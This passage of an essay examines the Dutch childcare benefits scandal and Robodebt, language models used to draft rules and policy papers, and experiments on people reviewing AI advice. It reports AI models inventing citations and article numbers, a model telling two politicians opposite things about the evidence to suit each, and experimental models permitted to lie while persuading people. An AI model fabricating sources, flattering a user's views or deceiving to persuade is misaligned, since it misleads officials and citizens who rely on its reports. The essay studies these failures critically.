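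In March 2017 the benefits office's legal specialist advised its managers to compensate the CAF 11 parents. The managers did not follow the advice, and nobody told Wiebes about it. In August the national ombudsman's report on the case also recommended compensation. A month later, Wiebes told parliament that there was no sign that parents had suffered unnecessary harm, an answer he has since called idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, treated CAF 11 as an isolated case until 2019, when questions from journalists and members of parliament led officials to re-examine it.

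The managers also had a financial reason not to look too closely. The benefits office received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recoup it by preventing wrongful payments. A payment stopped by mistake would have looked like a saving unless someone later reversed the decision.

In Australia, the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme, and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The current government says that ministers in the previous government ignored repeated warnings from victims, public servants and lawyers. This account comes from a political opponent, but The New Daily reports that the inquiry also heard evidence that officials ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. Debt collectors then asked people for the money, repeating any error in the department's figures.

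The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that averaging as used in the scheme was neither accurate nor lawful. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to investigate how such a "patently unreliable" method came to be used, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Her report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She also criticised the offices of the ombudsman and the information commissioner, two of the bodies that might have stopped it (barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

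The Dutch committee found that the tax service, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The second inquiry, covering a longer period, warned that the same thing could happen again, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

### Proof and appeal

In both countries, the burden of proof fell in practice on the people accused, who had to supply the evidence and lost if it was missing. Dutch officials could reclaim several years of benefit because a parent lacked one document, and they often assumed that parents were acting in bad faith. Australian officials averaged people's income because they had no record of what people earned each fortnight, and left claimants to disprove the debt. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people would have needed payslips more than five years old.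 The department could have asked employers for the dates of payment, and it had far more time and staff than someone who had just lost a job.

Appeals failed in opposite ways in the two countries. Dutch parents waited far too long for decisions on their objections, and the officials who reviewed the objections were not independent enough of those who had made the original decision. Parents who went to court often lost because the judges thought they did not have to consider whether the repayment was proportionate. The risk score played little part in these disputes, which were about a missing document rather than why the computer had picked that family to provide one.

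Australians who appealed their debts could win. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases. But each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept sending other people debts based on the same method. It stopped only after a case reached the Federal Court in 2019.

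A faulty system can also look accurate because few people appeal. Suppose a department sends 1,000 debt notices, 500 of them wrong, and 100 of the people wrongly accused appeal and win. The other 400 pay because they are frightened, have lost their payslips or assume the computer must be right. Since 900 notices stood, the department concludes that it is right 90% of the time, when it is right only half the time. To learn the real error rate, it would have to investigate a random sample of the notices that nobody contested.

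Moving the burden of proof to the state also causes errors. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the Dutch finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims of the scandal and paid each of them €30,000 or more. This comes to at least €600 million, which the ministry will not ask the parents to repay. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians had again ignored internal warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims. Still, a state can spread a loss of €600 million across millions of taxpayers more easily than a single family can pay €10,000 it was wrongly told it owes.

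### Paying for the damage

Both governments are still compensating people. In June 2026 an Australian judge approved a settlement of A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). It includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. An earlier settlement predated the Royal Commission's findings. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the government had wrongly collected. The government also planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption, the compensation could have reduced recipients' benefits.

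The Dutch bill is much larger. In October 2026, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that the redress budget was approaching €12 billion and that thousands of objections were awaiting a decision. The government has assessed nearly all the parents who applied, according to its progress report (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026*, 2026), but many still await additional compensation. The government hopes to finish by the end of 2027. One foundation handling these claims was completing about 300 a month in September and would need to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

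The total may still rise. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to questions that three members of parliament put to the government (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### Was anyone responsible?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a *responsibility gap*. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The makers of a learning machine do not write the rules it learns, and its users may not know them. If it causes harm nobody could have foreseen, it seems unfair to blame anyone, and blaming the machine is pointless.

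Critics reply that institutions, not technology, create these gaps in responsibility. Political theorists had long ago described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that none seems responsible for the result. The Dutch committee found a similar pattern, in which officials and ministers each marked out their own part of the problem and nobody took moral responsibility for the whole.

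The two scandals strongly support the critics. Australia's income averaging involved no learning, so its results were predictable. The Dutch model did learn its weights, but people decided to give it data on nationality, to hide the reasons for its outputs from caseworkers and to reclaim a year's benefit for a small mistake. At nearly every step, someone knew enough to object and had some power to change what was done.

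The critics' reply is less convincing for a system whose errors no reasonable test could have found. If a government tested such a system carefully and it still harmed people, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, which would leave a responsibility gap. But the government could still be held accountable by having to explain why it used the system, reverse the decisions and compensate those harmed.

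Compensation alone does not hold decision-makers accountable, because taxpayers usually pay for it instead of them. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but the same four parties formed the next government a year later. A more useful safeguard is to decide, before introducing a system, who must explain its decisions and has the power to stop it. In the Netherlands, the finance ministry collected the debts and the social affairs ministry was responsible for the policy, so each could say the other was responsible when parents asked for help.

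## Language models in the writing of rules and policy papers

The Dutch and Australian systems applied rules that people had written. Governments now also use language models to help write rules, and to write the reports that ministers read before deciding on them. Unlike a risk score, a language model's advice can come with a justification of any length. But the justification may be unrelated to how the model produced the advice, and may cite evidence that does not exist.

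### From sorting comments to drafting rules

A US agency that wants to make or repeal a rule must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments, answer the significant ones and explain its decision. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that finds rules to rescind and drafts the documents to rescind them.

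In January 2026 the news outlet ProPublica reported that more than 100 Department of Transportation staff had attended a demonstration of Google's Gemini the month before. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. He had it draft a proposal on a topic suggested by the audience, but the draft seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. Staff are supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers.

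So far, the plans are better documented than the results. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft one unpublished aviation rule, and two administration officials dismissed as posturing the department's claim to be leading the government in this use of AI. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team set up under Elon Musk, proposed using AI to rescind half of all federal rules by January 2026. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, later reported that the expected large number of repeals had not appeared.

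European ministers use chatbots less formally. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day using one to structure his thoughts. When the campaign group AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots as minister. The group's report, *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, adds that the British government released seven questions its technology secretary had put to ChatGPT, then rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

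### Studies that nobody wrote

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments. Three cases from 2025 show how such errors are discovered.

In May 2025 a White House commission published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies the report cited did not exist. The report attributed a paper on anxiety in teenagers to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written it. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version. It did not say whether anyone had used AI, but some web addresses in the footnotes contained a tag that OpenAI's software produces.

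The consultancy Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist and quoted an invented passage from a court judgment on Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

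The Canadian broadcaster CBC found that an education plan for Newfoundland and Labrador cited at least 15 sources that don't exist. One was a film that appears only as a made-up example in a university's citation guide. Academics suspected that AI had generated the fake sources, and the province promised corrections.

Anyone with a library catalogue could have found these errors, so evidently nobody had checked the references before publication. Errors in a model's description of a real study are harder to catch, because someone has to read the study. When they issued corrections, the American and Australian governments both said that the substance of their reports was unaffected. That may be true, since a report with hundreds of references can lose a few and still be right. But if the conclusions did not depend on the cited evidence, readers still need to know the basis for them.

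### Reasons a court will accept

American courts strike down an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary or capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. They judge the agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, and those reasons must be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that the explanation was contrived.

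In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes asking ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit on ozone in the air. ChatGPT recommended a cut from 70 parts per billion to 60. The agency could not lawfully adopt 60 on ChatGPT's recommendation alone. It would have to review the health evidence, compare other limits and explain its choice. Coglianese sees no legal bar to relying on an AI tool that has proved reliable, and thinks that refusing to use one that has outperformed people would almost certainly be arbitrary. But a tool can be shown to be reliable in this way only on questions that recur, and the agency essentially sets one national limit for each pollutant.

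Suppose the agency's head likes the recommendation but cannot say why the model recommended 60. She asks the model for a justification and gets forty pages citing real studies. If she signs them without further work, her actual reason for choosing 60 is that the model recommended it, and the justification is contrived in much the same way as the one for the census question. If her scientists check the studies, compare 60 with 65 and 70, and persuade her that 60 is best, she has reasons of her own, and the law does not require an official to have thought of a policy first.

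Her scientists might still look harder for evidence that supports 60 than for evidence against it. They could also ask the model to argue for 65 and for 70. If all three arguments are equally persuasive, the one for 60 is no evidence that 60 is right.

Coglianese's criticism applies more to chatbots that answer from existing text than to current AI agents. An agent could analyse the health data itself and hand over its code. The agency's scientists could then check the work as they would a contractor's, so the official would no longer be deferring to an opaque adviser on those steps. But it would be hard to find enough people to do the checking. Ascher, a policy lawyer, suggests that agencies should not use a model's output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. For example, a lawyer can easily check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but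 not whether it is consistent with all of them.

Summarizing public comments is a borderline case. Suppose 10,000 comments arrive, 20 of them raise serious objections, and a model's summary leaves out two of the 20. If staff check 200 comments at random, they have only about a 4% chance of reading at least one of the two omitted objections. Yet a court could strike down the rule because the agency never answered them. Ascher proposes better tests, such as running the model on the comments from a past rule and comparing its summary with the agency's own.

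Former officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn actions in which agencies had used AI. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports a similar warning from another former official, Lauren McFerran, who chaired the National Labor Relations Board until 2024. She said that a court would look for a rational connection between the evidence and the decision, and might not find one if part of the process was a "black box".

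This seems right for careless uses, but opacity alone should not invalidate a rule. Judges cannot inspect an official's thinking either, so they rely on the written record. An agency that used an opaque forecast could include the forecast's past errors in that record and explain why it was accurate enough for the decision.

In May 2026, a judge rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination in the cancellation of humanities grants. The government had cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. DOGE employees had given ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked it to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The judge wrote that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", according to an extract on SDNY Blog. She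 also found that nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's answers made sense.

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) based her decision on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority over the grants. She did not rule for the plaintiffs on their claim that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, so the case does not settle how an AI-written justification would fare under that standard.

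The plaintiffs also had unusually good evidence, including emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the employees who had used ChatGPT. People who challenge a rule usually get only the record the agency compiled, and courts presume that officials did their work properly. Agencies do not say which rules they wrote with AI, and AI-written text can pass unnoticed, so a challenger may never learn there is anything to contest. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, describes this problem in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

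Courts will therefore probably catch invented studies and unanswered objections more often than polished reasoning that no official considered. Broughel (*A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, 2026) warns that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications without better decisions. The legal test could encourage this, because a model can produce a thorough-looking record much faster than an agency can think through a decision.

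### Whether being right is enough

Even if the advice is correct and the courts are satisfied, citizens may object to being governed by it. The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to order him to eat it. On Estlund's view, a government may coerce people only if it can justify its power in terms that every reasonable citizen could accept, and reasonable citizens disagree about who the experts are.

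John Danaher extended this argument to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He argued that people should be able to understand and take part in the decisions that bind them, and that opaque algorithms could shut them out even while improving those decisions.

The farmers below the reservoir have a complaint of this kind. If the official says that a safer town is worth a lost harvest, they can reply that she has undervalued the harvest, but she gives them no argument to answer if she says only that the system recommended four metres.

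One reply is that citizens already accept many decisions they cannot follow, such as those on interest rates and aircraft safety standards. Hardly anyone could follow the epidemic models of 2001 or 2020, but a few outsiders could, and they found real faults. A neural network is harder to criticize because critics can examine its data and its record but not its reasoning. That hardly matters for a hurricane forecast, since the record is better evidence than any argument about the reasoning.

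People are also wronged by bad outcomes. If the ministry rejects a more accurate forecast because nobody can explain it, and the town floods, the residents can fairly complain that the ministry left them in danger for the sake of a principle. They did not consent to that, just as the farmers did not consent to losing their water.

This reply works well for forecasts but much less well for recommendations. A ministry can publish a forecast's past errors and its own estimate of the harvest's value, and farmers can dispute both. A recommended ozone limit already contains a judgment about how much cost to impose on industry, and nobody elected the model to make that judgment. The model's accuracy cannot justify it, because people who agree on every prediction may still want different limits.

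The comment process is one of the few ways Americans can dispute a rule before it binds them. If one model summarises their comments and another drafts the replies, they may take part without anyone in government reading what they wrote. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer, told the panel at which McFerran spoke that officials could just as easily instruct a model to ignore every comment that mentions race.

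### How good the advice is

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) gave six language models the text of 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the most likely official justification of each. Each model answered five times. Another language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5 against the real justifications.

| Model | Overall closeness | Coverage of arguments | Factual agreement |
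|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap between the quality of its arguments and the accuracy of its facts. It made the right kinds of argument but supported them with invented article numbers, wrong dates and institutions that did not exist. A busy legislator who saw that the arguments made sense might not check these details.

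All the models did best on proposals that follow a familiar template, such as putting European Union directives into national law, which averaged 4.53 for closeness. They did worst on proposals whose motive was local and political. A proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.93, because the models wrote plausible general reasons instead of the real ones.

The scores are less impressive than they look because the judging model never gave less than 3 and tended to favour longer answers, and the three leading models wrote about twice as much as the others. Newer models would probably do better. More importantly, the test measured whether a model could reproduce the government's justification, not whether the law was a good idea. A high score means that a model can write the official case for a law without information about why anyone wanted it. This is useful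 for drafting, but it also makes contrived reasons very easy to produce.

Models may also tailor their advice to the person asking. AlgorithmWatch had a model answer emails from the offices of two German politicians, both asking what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The model told the centre-left politician's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the centre-right politician's office that it favoured caution, both times with medium confidence. The emails also stated each politician's worries, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the names alone. It did not happen in every test, and AlgorithmWatch did not measure how often it did. Still, both emails asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty, and an official who sent only one of them would have had no reason to suspect the reply.

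The models' advice on business strategy hardly varied where it should have. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) had seven leading models choose between opposing strategies, 50 times for each choice. Nearly all the models preferred distinctive products to low prices, long-term to short-term results, and using AI to assist workers rather than replace them.

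They then tested ChatGPT further in over 15,000 trials with different prompts. Nothing they tried reduced its preference for distinctive products or for assisting workers by as much as 2%. On the other five choices, much of the change came from reversing the order of the options, which made the favoured answer 19% less likely. In another 15,000 trials, describing different organisations, from technology startups to hospitals and banks, shifted the share of favoured answers by only 11% on average.

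The study had no correct answers to compare the advice with, so it cannot show how often the advice was wrong. For some of these choices, one answer may suit most companies. But low prices are clearly the right strategy for some businesses, and an adviser that recommends against them almost regardless of the company is not using the information it was given. The same preferences may not carry over to public policy. A finance ministry could test this by describing several very different economies to a model and checking whether its advice changes.

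### Many governments, few models

Governments that build their own chatbots may still be using the same few models. Britain's Redbox, which had over 6,000 users in 2025 before the government wound it down, passed officials' questions to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Switzerland's GovGPT runs on a model from Meta. If ten finance ministries receive the same advice from such tools, the agreement is weak evidence that the advice is right, just as agreement between models built on the same records was weak evidence in 2001.

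Uniform advice would also make mistakes harder to discover. Governments learn partly by watching what happens to those that chose differently. Suppose 20 countries must choose between policies A and B, and a model correctly gives A a 60% chance of being better. If all 20 adopt A and keep it for 20 years, there is a 40% chance that they all spend the whole period under the worse policy, so the average is 160 country-years under the worse policy. If two of them try B instead, and after five years every country can see which policy works better and switches to it, the average falls to 42 country-years, even though the two countries went against sound advice.

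Real comparisons are rarely so clear, because countries differ in other ways, and governments copied one another and hired the same consultancies long before they had chatbots. A small state with few economists may also gain more from good standard advice than it loses from less variety. But a developer can update a model and change its advice to dozens of governments overnight, which a consultancy cannot do.

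A model that tailors its answers to each politician would not restore useful variety. Governments would then disagree because of what their ministers already believed, and each would think the evidence was on its side.

### The CRAFT principles

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking*, offer policymakers five principles, whose initials spell the name:

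- **Control:** policymakers choose what the model does and remain able to do the work without it.
- **Rigour:** they treat its output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources.
- **Accountability:** a named person answers for each decision to which the model contributed.
- **Fairness:** they look for groups and ideas that the model has left out or misrepresented.
- **Transparency:** they disclose how they used the model, in more detail if it shaped the substance and not just the wording.

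Rigour would have prevented the embarrassments of 2025, since checking the references would have exposed the missing studies. Transparency would close the gap Dooling describes, because challengers would know which rules to examine. Fourie and colleagues follow their own advice by disclosing that a language model helped to collect and synthesise their material, criticised parts of the paper and drafted its summary table. An agency could easily print a similar statement with each rule.

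The principles come with no evidence that they work, and some would be easy to satisfy without achieving their purpose. For example, a named official can approve a draft she has barely read. Checking sources doesn't reveal whether a model would have told another minister the opposite, and an official cannot easily look for missing ideas if she doesn't know what they are. The principles also don't cover what to do when nobody has time to check, whereas Ascher says not to use the output in that case.

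Control may be the hardest thing for a government to regain. An agency that loses its experienced rule writers cannot do the work without the model, and it has fewer people who would notice the model's mistakes.

Officials could make the principles more demanding by adding a few inexpensive tests. Before relying on a recommendation, they could ask for it again with the options in reverse order, with the minister's party changed, and with the facts of a very different country. The advice should stay the same in the first two cases but may well need to change in the third. Officials could publish the prompts and answers with the policy so outsiders could repeat the tests.

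## Experiments on people who review AI advice

Most safeguards for AI advice have a person review it before a decision is made. This protects the public only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad. Dutch caseworkers had little chance of doing so, because they saw a risk score without the reasons for it. Several recent experiments gave reviewers much more information. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice.

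### Doctors with a language model

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and up to five passages the model had cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

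The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. But accuracy doesn't measure how well they judged the advice, because blindly copying a mostly accurate model would also have raised it. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two further measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often doctors switched to the model's answer when they were wrong at first and the model was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both, while someone who always copied the model would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

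| Measure | All cases | Doctor thought a citation supported the model | Doctor thought no citation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (adopting right advice) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the citations, because the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found at least one supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

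These figures are rough, since the 34.8% comes from only 23 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The doctors themselves rated the citations, and a doctor who already leaned towards the model's answer may have read the passages generously, so the citations may have caused only part of the difference. No group reconsidered the questions without the model, so some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking again.

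Officials are usually in a weaker position than these doctors. Each doctor had her own answer to defend, whereas a water official may have no idea how far to lower a reservoir until the system suggests four metres. The doctors' questions had agreed answers, and the display highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage, whereas a policy paper may cite dozens of documents on a question with no agreed answer. Officials can consult colleagues and take a week, which the doctors could not. But if nobody in a ministry forms a view before reading the advice, the ministry will probably resist wrong advice less often than the doctors did.

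### The 80% figure

In a widely reported study, people followed faulty AI advice about 80% of the time. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gave them puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, stated confidently, to others. Those participants consulted it about half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

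The 80% therefore leaves out everyone who chose not to ask the chatbot. Across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, people asked it and followed its answer about 42% of the time. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, since people without the chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong. Accuracy is a better guide to the harm, and it was 45.8% without the chatbot, 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also 12 percentage points more confident in their answers, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

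In a second experiment by Shaw and Nave, giving people more time did not make them less likely to follow wrong answers from the AI. People with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they asked for, and people with unlimited time followed 74.6%.

### Noticing that an adviser is bad

A reviewer who cannot judge each piece of advice might still learn over time that an adviser is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants answered alone and then discussed five of the questions with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants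 learned the right answer after each conversation and others did not.

The table shows how often the model persuaded people in the fifth conversation. In the first two rows, people had been unsure of their answer, and the model was right about half the time. In the last two rows, people had been confident and correct, so the model was always wrong.

| Participants | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
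|---|---|---|
| Unsure, learned the right answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, did not learn them | 90% | 89% |
| Confident, learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident, did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the right answers trusted the bad adviser much less than the good one, while people who did not learn them trusted the two about equally (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance). The second group's trust was high from the first conversation.

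The participants in these experiments were psychology students, and the researchers told the model to argue as persuasively as it could and allowed it to lie. The results therefore show how little people may notice when an assistant misleads them, but not how often ordinary assistants do so. A hurricane forecaster finds out within days whether a model was right, but an official who takes advice on tax or border policy may never find out, which puts her in the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

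### Explanations and expressions of doubt

Governments often respond to worries about opaque advice by asking for explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess the prices of used cars with the help of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the system's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation of each.

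People given the extra information were more willing to agree with the system than the other group, but no better at spotting its mistakes. They followed more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Their overall accuracy was higher (66.9% against 61.8%) because most of the advice was right.

Much of the change came from cases in which the two assessments agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether its assessments agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Even so, people rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice when they could see that the assessments agreed, compared with 37.5% when they could not. Because both assessments came from the same model, a minister would make the same mistake by counting two systems with correlated errors as independent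 advisers. Showing people that the assessments disagreed hardly affected what they did.

Many current models also display a *chain of thought*, the text a model generates before its answer, or a summary of it. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this text resembles human deliberation and may lead people to treat the model as a superior thinker, even though it may not describe how the model reached its answer. They offer no experiment and accept that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference, but they still want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all.

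That goes too far for government. If a model writes that the snow above the reservoir holds 40% more water than usual, an official can check the figure even if it played no part in producing the advice. She should treat the text as a list of claims to check, and not trust it more because it looks thoughtful.

Explanations could instead draw attention to an AI system's uncertainty. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Everyone saw how certain the system was and could open the two documents it had used. Some also got an explanation of the verdict, while others were told why the system was uncertain, for example because the documents conflicted. Every group rated the documents as the most useful information,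 but people who got an explanation used them less, and went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

The evidence on simpler warnings is mixed. Warren and colleagues cite studies in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not improve people's accuracy. A warning helps a reviewer only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a model hedges every answer, its users will only become more reluctant to accept any of them.

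### Persuading the public

Citizens must also decide whether to accept AI advice, and governments or campaigners may use AI to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament, even when the humans chose their topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity. All conversations were in writing, which may not suit people who usually canvass in person.

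The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match a system limited to human typing speeds and message lengths.

AI also has an advantage on questions with right answers. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisers. People ended up choosing the adviser's answer in 83% of their conversations with the model and 65% of those with a human. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the model correctly judged afterwards that it was an AI. The model still persuaded 69% of these people in the final conversation, so labels on AI advice may do little to protect the public.

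Being persuaded is a good sign that a claim is true only if true claims persuade people much more often than false ones. Jones and colleagues measured this in the same experiment. In the final conversation, the humans persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one. Someone who began at even odds and found a human adviser convincing should therefore have been about 66% confident that the adviser's answer was right. The language model persuaded people 78% of the time with right answers and 63% with wrong ones, so someone who found it convincing should have been only about 55% confident. The gap between 78% and 63% narrowly missed statistical significance, so even 55% may be too high.

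An adviser's extra facts are a good reason to be persuaded only if they are true, and few people can check them during a conversation. Checking them afterwards would be well worthwhile. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found false statements in 94% of the conversations where the language model argued for a wrong answer, but in only 7% of those where it argued for a right one. One false statement was therefore far better evidence about the answer than how convincing the argument felt. The contrast may be weaker when a model is wrong by mistake, since it could argue from true facts to a wrong conclusion.

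If a ministry used such a system to convince the farmers below the reservoir, their agreement would be weak evidence that the order was right, because it would mainly show that the system was persuasive.

### When people reject good advice

People also make mistakes by *under-reliance*, which means following an adviser less than its accuracy warrants, so making reviewers more suspicious will not always help. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people may ignore accurate systems because they have seen those systems make mistakes or because they overrate their own ability.

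The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that the model was right on 87.5% of the questions, so the doctors would have done better by copying it every time than by reviewing it. They avoided 31 of its errors but answered 67 questions wrong after it had given them the right answer. Even when they thought no citation supported the model, it was right in 50 of the 75 cases where either it or the doctors, but not both, had been right. Reviewers who handled every disagreement perfectly would have reached 94% accuracy, so human review could have improved on the model, but these doctors' review did not.

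A simple rule shows when review improves accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *r* the share of wrong advice that the reviewer rejects, and *s* the share of right advice that she rejects. Review helps only if

(1 − a) × r > a × s

In the used-car experiment, the people who saw only the verdict rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice. For every 100 pieces of advice, 25 of which were wrong, they corrected about 11 errors and introduced about 24. If the advice had been right 95% of the time and they had rejected it at the same rates, they would have corrected about 2 errors and introduced about 31.

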